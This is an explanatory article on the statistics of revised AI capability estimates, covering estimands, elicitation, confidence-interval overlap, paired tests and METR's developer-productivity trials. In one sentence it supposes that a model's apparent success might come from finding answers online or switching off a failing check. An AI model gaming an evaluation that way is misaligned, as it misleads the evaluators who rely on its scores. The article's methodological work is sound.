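# Statistical tests for whether a revised AI capability estimate overturns an earlier one

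## What would it mean for a new estimate to overturn an old one?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a faulty program, answer a chemistry question or break into a practice computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests and publish the results as numbers. They often measure the same thing more than once, for example after somebody finds a bug in the grading or tries the old model with better tools. The later number sometimes shows that the earlier one was a mistake, but that depends on why the two differ and on exactly what the first publication claimed.

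### How a score comes about

The evaluator starts with a model and a set of tasks. The next step is elicitation, which covers everything the evaluator does to get the model to show its ability: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process) and the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps). The model attempts each task once or several times. A scoring rule turns each attempt into a mark, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the marker may be an automatic test, a human expert or another language model. Finally, the evaluator combines the marks, usually into an average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls this whole set of procedures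 the evaluation protocol. According to the guide, evaluators can badly misjudge a model at the elicitation step, either by missing abilities that do not show under default settings or by tuning the prompts so closely to the test items that the score overstates the model's ability.

Each of these choices can change the score. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that scores on tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, were 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when only a single attempt counted. On another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the marking, and GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model did. Huang concludes that a score describes the model together with its scaffold, tools, budget and marker. A claim about the model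 alone needs a study that varies those other parts.

In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity an evaluator sets out to measure. Here, its definition includes the model, the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring rule. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) separates the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). In one of its examples, two patients start the same treatment and have the same outcome, but one also took an extra medicine, so the identical measurements give different information about the treatment. Similarly, if two models both score 60%, but one had a single attempt per task and the other had ten, the identical scores give different information about the models' capabilities.

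Even a plain average on a fixed benchmark can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The same set of answers can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

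### How far luck can move it

An average over a limited number of tasks carries random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. For marks of 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks solved and $n$ the number of tasks. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here about 50% to 70%. A confidence interval is a range built by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. The 95% belongs to the method over many uses, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress, and only when the assumptions behind the calculation hold. It is not the probability that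 this one interval contains the truth.

Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into the sum of two parts. The first comes from which tasks happened to be in the test, and the second from randomness in the model's attempts at them. More attempts per task reduce only the second part, so reducing the first requires more tasks. In a worked case where the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, making six attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by five ninths, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds.

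Published gaps are often small. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In 39 of the pairs, the public records were not enough to establish a winner, because the interval for the difference included zero or the gap was smaller than 2 points.

One widely quoted measure, the 50% time horizon from the evaluation group METR, is a length of time rather than a percentage. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them much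 faster.

Time horizon estimates are much less precise than figures in hours and minutes suggest. The published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval is wide partly because there are too few tasks hard enough to test recent models.

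### Four reasons for a different number

Suppose a first report says that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and a second report gives 68%. Four quite different stories fit.

- Random error: the evaluator draws 100 fresh tasks from the same pool, changes nothing else, and the model happens to solve 68.
- A mistake in scoring or analysis: the grader had rejected eight correct answers over a stray space, and the repaired grader gives 68 on the same transcripts.
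- A changed instrument, meaning the tasks or the elicitation: the same model gets five attempts at each task instead of one, and solves 68.
- A changed model: the developer ships an update under the old product name, and the update solves 68.

Only the broken grader would make the earlier score of 60 a wrong measurement of what the evaluator set out to measure. If the difference is due only to chance, both scores are noisy estimates of the same quantity, and the sensible response is to pool them into 64% of 200 tasks. If the new score came from allowing five attempts or testing an updated model, the two scores measure different quantities, and both can be correct.

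Real revisions tend to mix these reasons. According to its update log, METR corrected an analysis mistake in March 2026, and it has also moved to a larger task suite. An evaluator who believes that only the prompt changed may also be wrong, because the model being served may differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different abilities, for instance with a shorter context length or with its internal numbers stored at lower precision, and that evaluators may struggle to spot this from aggregate results.

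Scores on their own cannot sort a changed instrument from a changed model. The reason is visible in the equation that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to put models and benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. Capability and difficulty affect the score only through their difference, so if the slope is unchanged, a one-unit gain in capability raises the score as much as a one-unit drop in difficulty. The old model's score on the new benchmark would separate the two effects, but if neither publication reports that score, it can't be calculated from the two scores they do report.

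### Three kinds of claim

Whether a new estimate overturns an old one also depends on what the evaluator originally claimed. Suppose a report makes three claims about a model's skill at cyberattacks. The first is a score under a stated protocol, 12 of 100 tasks solved with a plain scaffold and one attempt each. The second is an upper limit on what the model can do, about 20% even with serious effort at elicitation. The third is a verdict that the model is below the danger threshold, which its developer had set at 50%.

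Now a different team gives the same model a better scaffold and a larger token budget, and it solves 41 of the 100 tasks. The score of 12% stands, because anyone who repeats the original protocol should get something close to 12% again. The new result overturns the upper limit, provided the successes are genuine and the model did not, for example, find the answers online or switch off a failing check. It does not settle the verdict. 41% is below 50%, but its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 51%, and nobody has shown that the second team elicited the model's full capability either.

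If the first team instead found that its grader had wrongly passed three attempts, its score would fall from 12% to 9%, but the upper limit and the verdict would not change.

A single clear success above an upper limit is enough to overturn it, because the limit covers every way of eliciting the model up to some level of effort. That level is hard to set. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes the amount of post-training enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but notes that there will always be some further way to improve the model's performance, which leaves no clear boundary. An upper limit published without a stated level of effort is hard to refute fairly or to defend, because the two sides can always disagree about whether the new method counted.

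Many published claims do not make clear which kind they are. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. A test of one small model with its reasoning switched off can therefore be reported in an abstract, and then in a headline, as showing that AI cannot do the job. When a stronger configuration later succeeds, that result refutes the broad claim, but the original measurement may still be sound.

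### What a significance test can settle

With a significance test, an evaluator can ask how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up if nothing but random error separated the two results. The answer is the P value. For 60% and 68%, with each figure resting on its own draw of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{4.9^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}.$$

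The gap of 8 points is about 1.2 standard errors, and P is about 0.24, so chance could easily account for it. But as Greenland and colleagues point out, a large P value shows only that the data are not unusual under the assumptions of the test. These data would also be unsurprising if the true gain were 8 points, or 15.

With 400 tasks on each side and the same percentages, the standard error of the difference drops to 3.4 points and P to about 0.02, so luck alone is now a poor explanation. This doesn't mean that luck has a 2% chance of being the explanation, since the calculation assumes that luck is the only cause. The test can't identify what else might have caused the difference, because an updated model, extra attempts and a faulty grader would all give the same 0.02. According to Greenland and colleagues, a very small P value never shows which assumption failed. To find out, the evaluator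 has to check the model version, provider, code, settings and transcripts, or run the old configuration again.

A small P value also does not show that the gap matters. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's principles on P values, which include warnings that a P value does not measure the size or importance of an effect and that policy decisions should not rest only on whether it passes a threshold. That applies equally to a decision to withdraw a published claim.

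In the case of the faulty grader, the evaluator needs no significance test, because regrading the same transcripts adds no new random variation. The published score of 60% was wrong, and it would still have been wrong if the bug had failed the model on only one task instead of eight, making the corrected score 61%. A test that treated the two scores as separate samples would then find no significant difference, since the gap would be a fraction of the standard error.

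## Do overlapping confidence intervals show that two estimates agree?

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two estimates agree. Many readers assume they do, and they take a gap between the intervals to mean that the difference is real. This overlap rule fails on the earlier example of a model that scores 60% in one report and 68% in another, with 400 tasks behind each figure. The 95% intervals run from 55.2% to 64.8% and from 63.4% to 72.6%, so they overlap by more than a point, yet the P value for the difference is about 0.02.

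If two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference between the estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap, so in that case the reader has to calculate whether it is.

### Why the intervals can overlap when the difference is significant

Take two estimates with standard errors $SE_1$ and $SE_2$. Since each 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, the two overlap as long as the gap between the estimates is smaller than

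$$1.96\,(SE_1+SE_2).$$

A significance test uses the standard error of the difference instead. If the estimates are independent, meaning that luck in one has no connection with luck in the other, their variances add. The difference is then significant at the 5% level when the gap is larger than

$$1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}.$$

The square root is always smaller than the plain sum, just as the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the sum of the other two. Adding the standard errors amounts to assuming that both estimates miss by their full margin at once, in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent.

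Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap rule with the standard test. Yasenov (2022), in *Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance*, works through an example adapted from their paper, with proportions of 56% and 44%. Each has a standard error of 3.51 percentage points, which is what 200 cases would give. The intervals are 49% to 63% and 37% to 51%, so they overlap. The standard error of the difference is

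$$\sqrt{3.51^2+3.51^2}\approx 4.96 \text{ points},$$

and the gap of 12 points is 2.4 times that, which gives a P value of about 0.016. The 95% interval for the difference itself runs from about 2 to 22 points and excludes zero.

If two independent estimates have equal standard errors and differ by between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals overlap even though the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. For two scores near 50% on 200 tasks each, that range is about 10 to 14 percentage points. Differences of this size are common when an evaluator revises a score.

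Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, fixed two proportions at 65% and 40% and varied the number of people in each group. With 30 to 57 people per group, the difference was significant but the intervals still overlapped. In this example, waiting for the intervals to separate takes about twice as much data as detecting a significant difference. They also describe a Texas survey in which about 67% of younger pupils and 42% of older ones agreed that cyclists must wear helmets. The intervals overlapped by 0.3 of a percentage point, and the P value was 0.0099.

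The overlap rule misses more real differences than the proper test does. If two runs are large enough for the proper test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a certain size, and their standard errors are equal, the overlap rule would detect that change only about 51% of the time. It also gives fewer false alarms, 0.6% instead of 5% when nothing has changed. Maghsoodloo (2010) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that the procedure distorts the significance level and reduces the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference). The loss of power is a serious drawback for somebody checking an old capability estimate. If the old figure was too low by that amount, the overlap rule would fail to overturn it about half the time, compared with one time in five for the proper test.

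The overlap rule and a direct test of the difference disagree less when one estimate is much more precise than the other. Intervals that just touch correspond to a P value of about 0.02 if one standard error is five times the other, and about 0.03 if it is ten times the other. The rule is therefore least misleading when a very large rerun follows a small first study.

### The overlap rule as a cautious screen

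The other half of the rule, that separate intervals mean a significant difference, holds even when the estimates are not independent. In general the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\rho\,SE_1SE_2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the random errors of the two estimates, from −1 to 1. The expression is largest at $\rho=-1$, where it equals $SE_1+SE_2$. If the intervals do not overlap, the gap is more than 1.96 times that sum, so it is also more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, whatever the correlation.

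When two 95% confidence intervals just touch, the P value for the difference is usually well below 0.05. If the intervals are independent and equally wide, the two estimates are 3.92 standard errors of a single estimate apart, or 2.77 standard errors of the difference. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a P value of 0.006 for this case.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) calls the gaps between top-tier and mid-tier models statistically significant because their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. In its results for HealthBench, a set of medical questions, Google's small Gemma3-4B model has an accuracy of 51.4% (48.4% to 54.4%) and the larger Gemma3-12B has 57.4% (54.4% to 60.4%). The intervals meet at 54.4%. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a P value of about 0.006 for the difference, which is stronger evidence than the touching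 intervals might suggest.

This use of the rule is sound because the paper claims that certain models differ, and separate intervals are enough to support that claim. Overlapping intervals would not show that two models are equally good. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, describes the same limit for analysts who compare intervals informally because they have no formal test. They can conclude that two estimates differ if the intervals are separate, but an overlap doesn't rule out a difference.

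*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) reports approximate 95% intervals so that readers can judge the overlap, but warns against using them for strong significance claims. On the Indonesian part of XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, the base model scores 52.0% ± 4.4 and the paper's modified model, ACROS, scores 59.4% ± 4.3. The intervals overlap from 55.1% to 56.4%, so a reader who checks only for overlap could miss that the two scores, treated as independent, differ by 2.4 standard errors, with a P value of about 0.02. This is only modest evidence that ACROS helps, because the table has many cells, and with enough cells a P value of 0.02 will turn up by chance.

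One advantage of the overlap rule over the full calculation is that it doesn't require knowing the correlation $\rho$. Reports often give a score and an interval for each model without the task-by-task results, so outside readers can't work out $\rho$. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is statistically significant whatever the value of $\rho$.

In practice this is a weak reason. When both runs use the same tasks, their results are usually positively correlated, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models. The independent formula then overestimates the standard error of the difference, sometimes by a lot. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models on the same 100 questions before and after extra training, and its paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

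A reader who has only the published intervals can usually test the difference between the estimates in a minute. Dividing the full width of a symmetric 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, and the test uses the two estimates and their standard errors. Checking for overlap is useful for a first look at a chart. If the intervals don't overlap and each one is sound, random error is a poor explanation for the difference between those two results. If they do overlap, the reader still has to do the calculation.

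Even separate intervals need more careful reading when a chart shows many models, because someone who searches ten models for the widest gap between any two is making 45 comparisons. Cumming suggests using a P value benchmark of 0.01 instead of 0.05 in such cases, or making a formal adjustment. Separate intervals, like a small P value, also don't identify the cause of a difference.

### Intervals that match the test

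Since 95% intervals are too long for comparing two estimates by eye, one remedy is to draw shorter ones. Two independent estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly at the 5% level when the gap between them is more than 2.77 times that standard error. Intervals that extend half that distance, 1.386 standard errors, on each side of the estimate touch at exactly that gap. Their confidence level is 83.4%. In the example of 56% and 44%, the shorter intervals run from about 51.1% to 60.9% and from 39.1% to 48.9%, so they do not overlap, which agrees with the test.

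Simulations give the same answer. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of overlap written for ecologists, reports simulations that repeatedly drew two samples from populations with the same mean. In a typical set of 10,000 rounds, the samples' 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the overlap rule falsely indicated a difference in about one round in 200. Their 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, close to the 95% expected from a test at the 5% level.

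Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, had earlier examined the method with algebra and simulations. They recommend how to use it where no standard test exists. Their example is the effective dose in a toxicity experiment, which researchers find by fitting a curve to the share of insects that die at each dose. METR's 50% time horizon is also read off a fitted curve, and its overlapping intervals have led to a separate dispute. The suitable test is less obvious for such quantities than for two percentages, so comparing intervals is more tempting.

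The 83.4% level holds only for independent estimates with equal standard errors. If one standard error is twice the other, the matching level is about 86%, and if it is five times the other, about 90%. Correlation matters more, since a correlation of 0.5 between estimates with equal standard errors lowers the matching level to about 67%. A chart of several models tested on the same tasks may therefore need a different level for each pair.

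Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, propose a way around this. The analyst first tests the difference between every pair of estimates, then searches for the confidence level at which overlap on the chart matches as many of the test results as possible. The software flags any pair for which overlap and the test result still disagree. They tried this on an experiment about party loyalty, in which people chose which of two students should get a scholarship. Overlap of the 95% intervals disagreed with the test in seven of 30 comparisons. At any level from 81.7% to 86.3%, overlap matched the test in all 30.

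Cumming has a practical objection to special intervals of this kind. Readers expect error bars to show 95% intervals, and many will read 83.4% intervals that way and think the estimates more precise than they are. He prefers to keep the familiar bars and judge how far they overlap. His measure is the overlap divided by the average length of one arm, where an arm is the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval:

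- an overlap of one full arm gives a P value of about 0.2;
- an overlap of half an arm gives about 0.05;
- intervals that just touch give about 0.01;
- a space of half an arm between them gives about 0.001.

These benchmarks are slightly conservative. For intervals of equal width, for instance, the P value reaches 0.05 at an overlap of 0.59 of an arm. Cumming found them accurate enough when each sample has at least 10 members and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other. They also work for percentages, where the relevant arms are the two that overlap. In the example of 56% and 44%, the overlap is 1.8 points, about a quarter of each 6.9-point arm, so the difference is significant.

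All of this applies only to independent estimates. Cumming's rules are not valid for two measurements of the same people, or by extension for two runs on the same tasks, because the separate intervals contain no information about the correlation between the two sets of results.

For a published revision, the difference with its own 95% interval is more useful than any of these drawings. A sentence such as "the score rose by 12 points (2 to 22)" shows how large the change might be, and readers can interpret it without a rule about error bars.

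### Two related mistakes

Another common check is whether the new estimate lies inside the old 95% confidence interval. Such an interval does not generally contain 95% of the estimates from exact repeats, so a result outside it isn't necessarily a sign of change. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, includes the belief that it does in a list of misreadings taken from Greenland and colleagues.

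About one exact repeat in six will fall outside the earlier estimate's 95% confidence interval, because the new estimate has random error too. If both runs are equally precise, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.41 times that of either run. The old interval extends 1.96 of its own standard errors to each side, which is only 1.39 standard errors of the difference. A repeat has an 83.4% chance of falling within that distance.

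That is an average over many first studies. If the first estimate was exactly right, 95% of equally precise repeats would fall inside its interval. If it was off by 1.96 standard errors, only half would. The average also depends on the repeat's size. A repeat with a quarter as many tasks has twice the standard error and falls inside the interval only about 62% of the time, while for a very large repeat the average rises towards 95%.

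Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, with a confidence interval from 50% to 70%, and then solves 71 of 100 fresh tasks from the same pool. The new score is outside the old interval, but the P value for the difference is about 0.10, which is too weak to show that the first estimate has been overturned. When the estimates are independent, checking whether the new score falls inside the old interval can only err by overstating the evidence for a difference, because a new score inside the interval is never significantly different from the old one. If the estimates share tasks and are highly correlated, however, a new score inside the interval can be significantly different.

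Misreading error bars causes a similar mistake. Some charts show one standard error to each side instead of a 95% interval, and both are drawn the same way. Bars of one standard error are about half as long and correspond to an interval of roughly 68%. According to Cumming, when two such bars just touch, the P value is 0.16 if the samples are large and equally precise. The gap between the bars must be about one standard error for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the overlap rule an "overlap myth" because it doesn't hold for any conventional type of error bar.

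Experienced researchers often make these mistakes too. Cumming cites a survey in which a large proportion of leading researchers in medicine, psychology and neuroscience had severe misconceptions about both kinds of error bar. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every group studied, including people with long experience.

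When a report does not explain its error bars, a reader can often work out what they show. If it gives a score on 100 tasks as "60% ± 4.9", the 4.9 matches the standard error calculated earlier, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide. A 95% interval of ±4.9 points would require about 384 tasks.

The table compares these rules for two independent estimates with equal standard errors. The points are for scores near 50% on 200 tasks each.

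| Rule for calling two results different | Gap needed, in standard errors of one estimate | Gap needed, in points | False alarms when nothing has changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New estimate lies outside the old 95% interval | 1.96 | 6.9 | 17% |
| Bars of one standard error do not overlap | 2.00 | 7.1 | 16% |
| Test of the difference at the 5% level | 2.77 | 9.8 | 5% |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 13.9 | 0.6% |

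With the same data, a revision of 8 points would therefore count as a change under two of the rules but not under the others.

### METR's trials of AI help for programmers

The overlap rule and the test give different results for METR's studies of software developers. Experienced contributors to open-source projects listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Comparing how long the two sets of tasks took gives the effect of the tools.

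In METR's original study, which ran from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR began another round in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more.

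The intervals overlap between 2% and 9% longer, and only the later one includes zero. Testing for a change requires comparing the two estimates with each other. A reader therefore can't conclude from the overlap that nothing changed, or from the inclusion of zero that a slowdown gave way to no effect.

These effects are ratios of times, so the comparison works better with logarithms, on which the published intervals are nearly symmetric. The early ratio of 1.19 becomes 0.174, and its interval runs from 0.020 to 0.329. Dividing the width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.079. The later ratio of 0.82 becomes −0.198, with an interval from −0.478 to 0.086 and a standard error of 0.144. If the estimates are independent,

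$$z=\frac{0.174-(-0.198)}{\sqrt{0.079^2+0.144^2}}\approx 2.3,$$

where $z$ is the gap divided by its standard error. The P value is about 0.02. Converted back, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 31% lower in the later round, with an interval from about 5% to 50% lower. Cumming's half-arm rule would point the same way, as the overlap is about 0.3 of an average arm on this scale.

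The calculation is still shaky for two reasons. First, it treats the rounds as independent, although 10 developers took part in both. If developers who gain more from AI in one round also tend to gain more in the other, the correlation is positive and the evidence for a change is stronger than the calculated $z$ indicates. A correlation of 0.3 would raise $z$ to 2.6, while a correlation of −0.5, which seems less likely, would lower it to 1.9. The published summary doesn't report the correlation. Second, the calculation assumes normally distributed error, which is a rough approximation when the later estimate comes from only ten developers.

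The early figure also covers everyone in the original study, while the later one covers only the ten developers who came back. If those ten already did better with AI than the other participants in early 2025, part of the gap between the two figures reflects who returned rather than a change over time. It would be fairer to compare each returning developer's later results with their own earlier ones.

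Selection is a more serious problem, because a better standard error would not fix it. METR found that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. The later round therefore measured the effect of AI on a narrower set of people and tasks, which is a different estimand from the one in early 2025.

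METR thinks these effects probably hide some of the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those AI helps most. If so, the 18% is likely too low, and the case for a real change is stronger. This argument is reasonable, and METR also believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI tools were speeding developers up more by early 2026. But other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times unreliable, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

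The newly recruited developers were not in the early study, so shared participants are not a problem for this comparison. They took 4% less time with AI (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Comparing this with the early result gives a $z$ of about 2.1, and the intervals again overlap. But METR recruited these developers from a more diverse set of projects, so the two groups' results might have differed even with the same tools. The selection effects also apply to the new group.

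So the overlap is no reason to say that the two rounds agree, and the test gives some reason to think they differ. The test cannot show how much of the difference came from better tools. Even a second result without flaws would not have shown that the first was wrong, because the first was about the tools of early 2025. But the later data do cast doubt on using the 19% slowdown to describe AI tools in general.

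Some readers made the opposite mistake. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, describes online claims that new METR research had shown an 18% productivity boost, and states that METR reported no such finding. The claims also get the arithmetic wrong, because finishing a task in 18% less time means completing about 22% more tasks per hour.

METR has published the data from both rounds, so other researchers can match the ten returning developers and estimate the correlation, but they cannot recover the tasks that developers never submitted. One of METR's proposals for future studies is to give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI.

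## How is a change in mean score tested when both runs use the same tasks?

If both runs used the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract the old score from the new one on each task and test the average difference. This paired test is usually more sensitive than a comparison of the two overall scores, and it can show a clear change when that comparison seems inconclusive.

Suppose an old run gets 100 of 200 questions right and a new run gets 116 right. Matching the answers by question gives four groups:

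| | New run right | New run wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old run right | 92 | 8 |
| Old run wrong | 24 | 76 |

The two runs score 50% and 58%, and their separate 95% intervals overlap (43.1% to 56.9% and 51.2% to 64.8%). A test that treats the runs as independent gives a standard error of 4.97 points for the difference, a $z$ of 1.6 and a P value of 0.11. A paired analysis of the same answers gives an interval of 2.6 to 13.4 points for the gain, which excludes zero.

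### Why shared questions sharpen the comparison

Written with variances, the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_{new}-\bar s_{old})=\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_{new})+\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_{old})-2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar s_{new},\bar s_{old}).$$

Shared questions make the last term, the covariance, positive, because an unusually easy set raises both scores and barely changes the gap between them.

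In the example, the variance of a single mark is 0.25 in the old run and 0.2436 in the new one. The covariance is the share of questions that both runs got right minus the product of the two scores, or 0.46 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.17. The variance of the difference on one question is therefore 0.25 + 0.2436 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.1536. Dividing by the 200 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.77 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 640 questions in each run for the same precision.

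Miller gets the same result without calculating a covariance. If $d_i$ is the new mark minus the old mark on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, then

$$SE_{paired}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 on 24 questions, −1 on 8 and 0 on the other 168. The gain of 8 percentage points is 2.9 standard errors, which gives a P value of about 0.004.

Miller recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of marks, which is 0.69 here. Many reports give none of these. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb for such cases, based on millions of question-level results. The paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. In the example, the rule gives a standard error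 of 3.5 points instead of 2.8, and a $z$ of 2.3, so a reader with only the two percentages would still have detected the change. The rule applies to right-or-wrong marks and models of similar ability. It fails on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing, because their marks are then nearly independent.

### McNemar's test, the permutation test and the bootstrap

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions, those that one run got right and the other got wrong. If nothing has changed, each of them was equally likely to favour either run, like a coin toss. The example has 32 discordant questions, and they split 24 to 8. The exact P value is the chance that 32 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly in either direction:

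$$P=2\Pr[\text{Binomial}(32,\tfrac12)\le 8]\approx 0.007.$$

The 168 questions with matching results do not affect this P value, but they affect the size of the change. A split of 24 to 8 on a benchmark of 2,000 questions would give the same P value but a gain of only 0.8 points. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that abandon an answer when a user objects. For example, in one model, the rates for two kinds of objection differed by less than a percentage point, but the odds ratio from the paired test was 0.30, or about three discordant questions one way for every ten the other way.

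McNemar's test needs marks of 0 or 1. The paired permutation test works with any marks, including partial credit and averages over several attempts. It rests on the idea that if the two runs are interchangeable, swapping the labels "old" and "new" on any question makes no difference. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the observed average difference, here 8 points.
2. For each question, toss a coin and swap the two marks if it lands heads.
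3. Recalculate the average difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Take as the P value the share of repetitions with a difference of at least 8 points in either direction.

A swap only changes the sign of a question's difference, so this procedure is also called the sign-flip test. In the example, swaps matter only on the 32 discordant questions. The P value is therefore 0.007, the same as McNemar's, and about 70 of the 10,000 repetitions would reach 8 points.

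The test also works for more complicated experiments. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave language models engineering problems with no physical solution, such as a disk spinning faster than its burst speed, and checked whether the models rejected them. In one experiment, two models answered each of 40 impossible designs under two answer formats. For each design, they added the two models' differences between formats and flipped the sign of the sum, so answers about the same design stayed together.

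The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the size of the change. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps its marks from both runs. The computer calculates the difference in mean score, repeats the draw perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the example, this gives roughly 2.5 to 13.5 points. Resampling the two runs separately is a common mistake that breaks the pairing and gives the unpaired interval, from about −1.7 to 17.7 points.

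Researchers disagree about how useful the bootstrap is. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the calculation is complicated. Wang shows that with enough questions the direct formula, the bootstrap and the sign test (which for right-or-wrong marks is McNemar's test) all come down to nearly the same number,

$$z\approx\frac{24-8}{\sqrt{24+8}}\approx 2.8.$$

For a benchmark scored right or wrong, McNemar's test and the paired interval are enough. The permutation test suits scores with several levels. The bootstrap is most useful for quantities with no simple standard error, such as a point read off a fitted curve, provided there are many questions.

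### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Wang applies Miller's split of random error, between the choice of questions and the model's varying answers, to paired differences, and calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. If $p(x)$ is the chance of solving question $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of a single answer to it, the variance of one question's difference is

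$$\operatorname{Var}(d)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[p_{new}(x)-p_{old}(x)\big]+\operatorname{E}_x\big[\sigma^2_{new}(x)+\sigma^2_{old}(x)\big].$$

The first term is the question noise. A question that is equally hard for both runs adds nothing to it, so it is large only when the change helps much more on some questions than on others. The second term is the answer noise.

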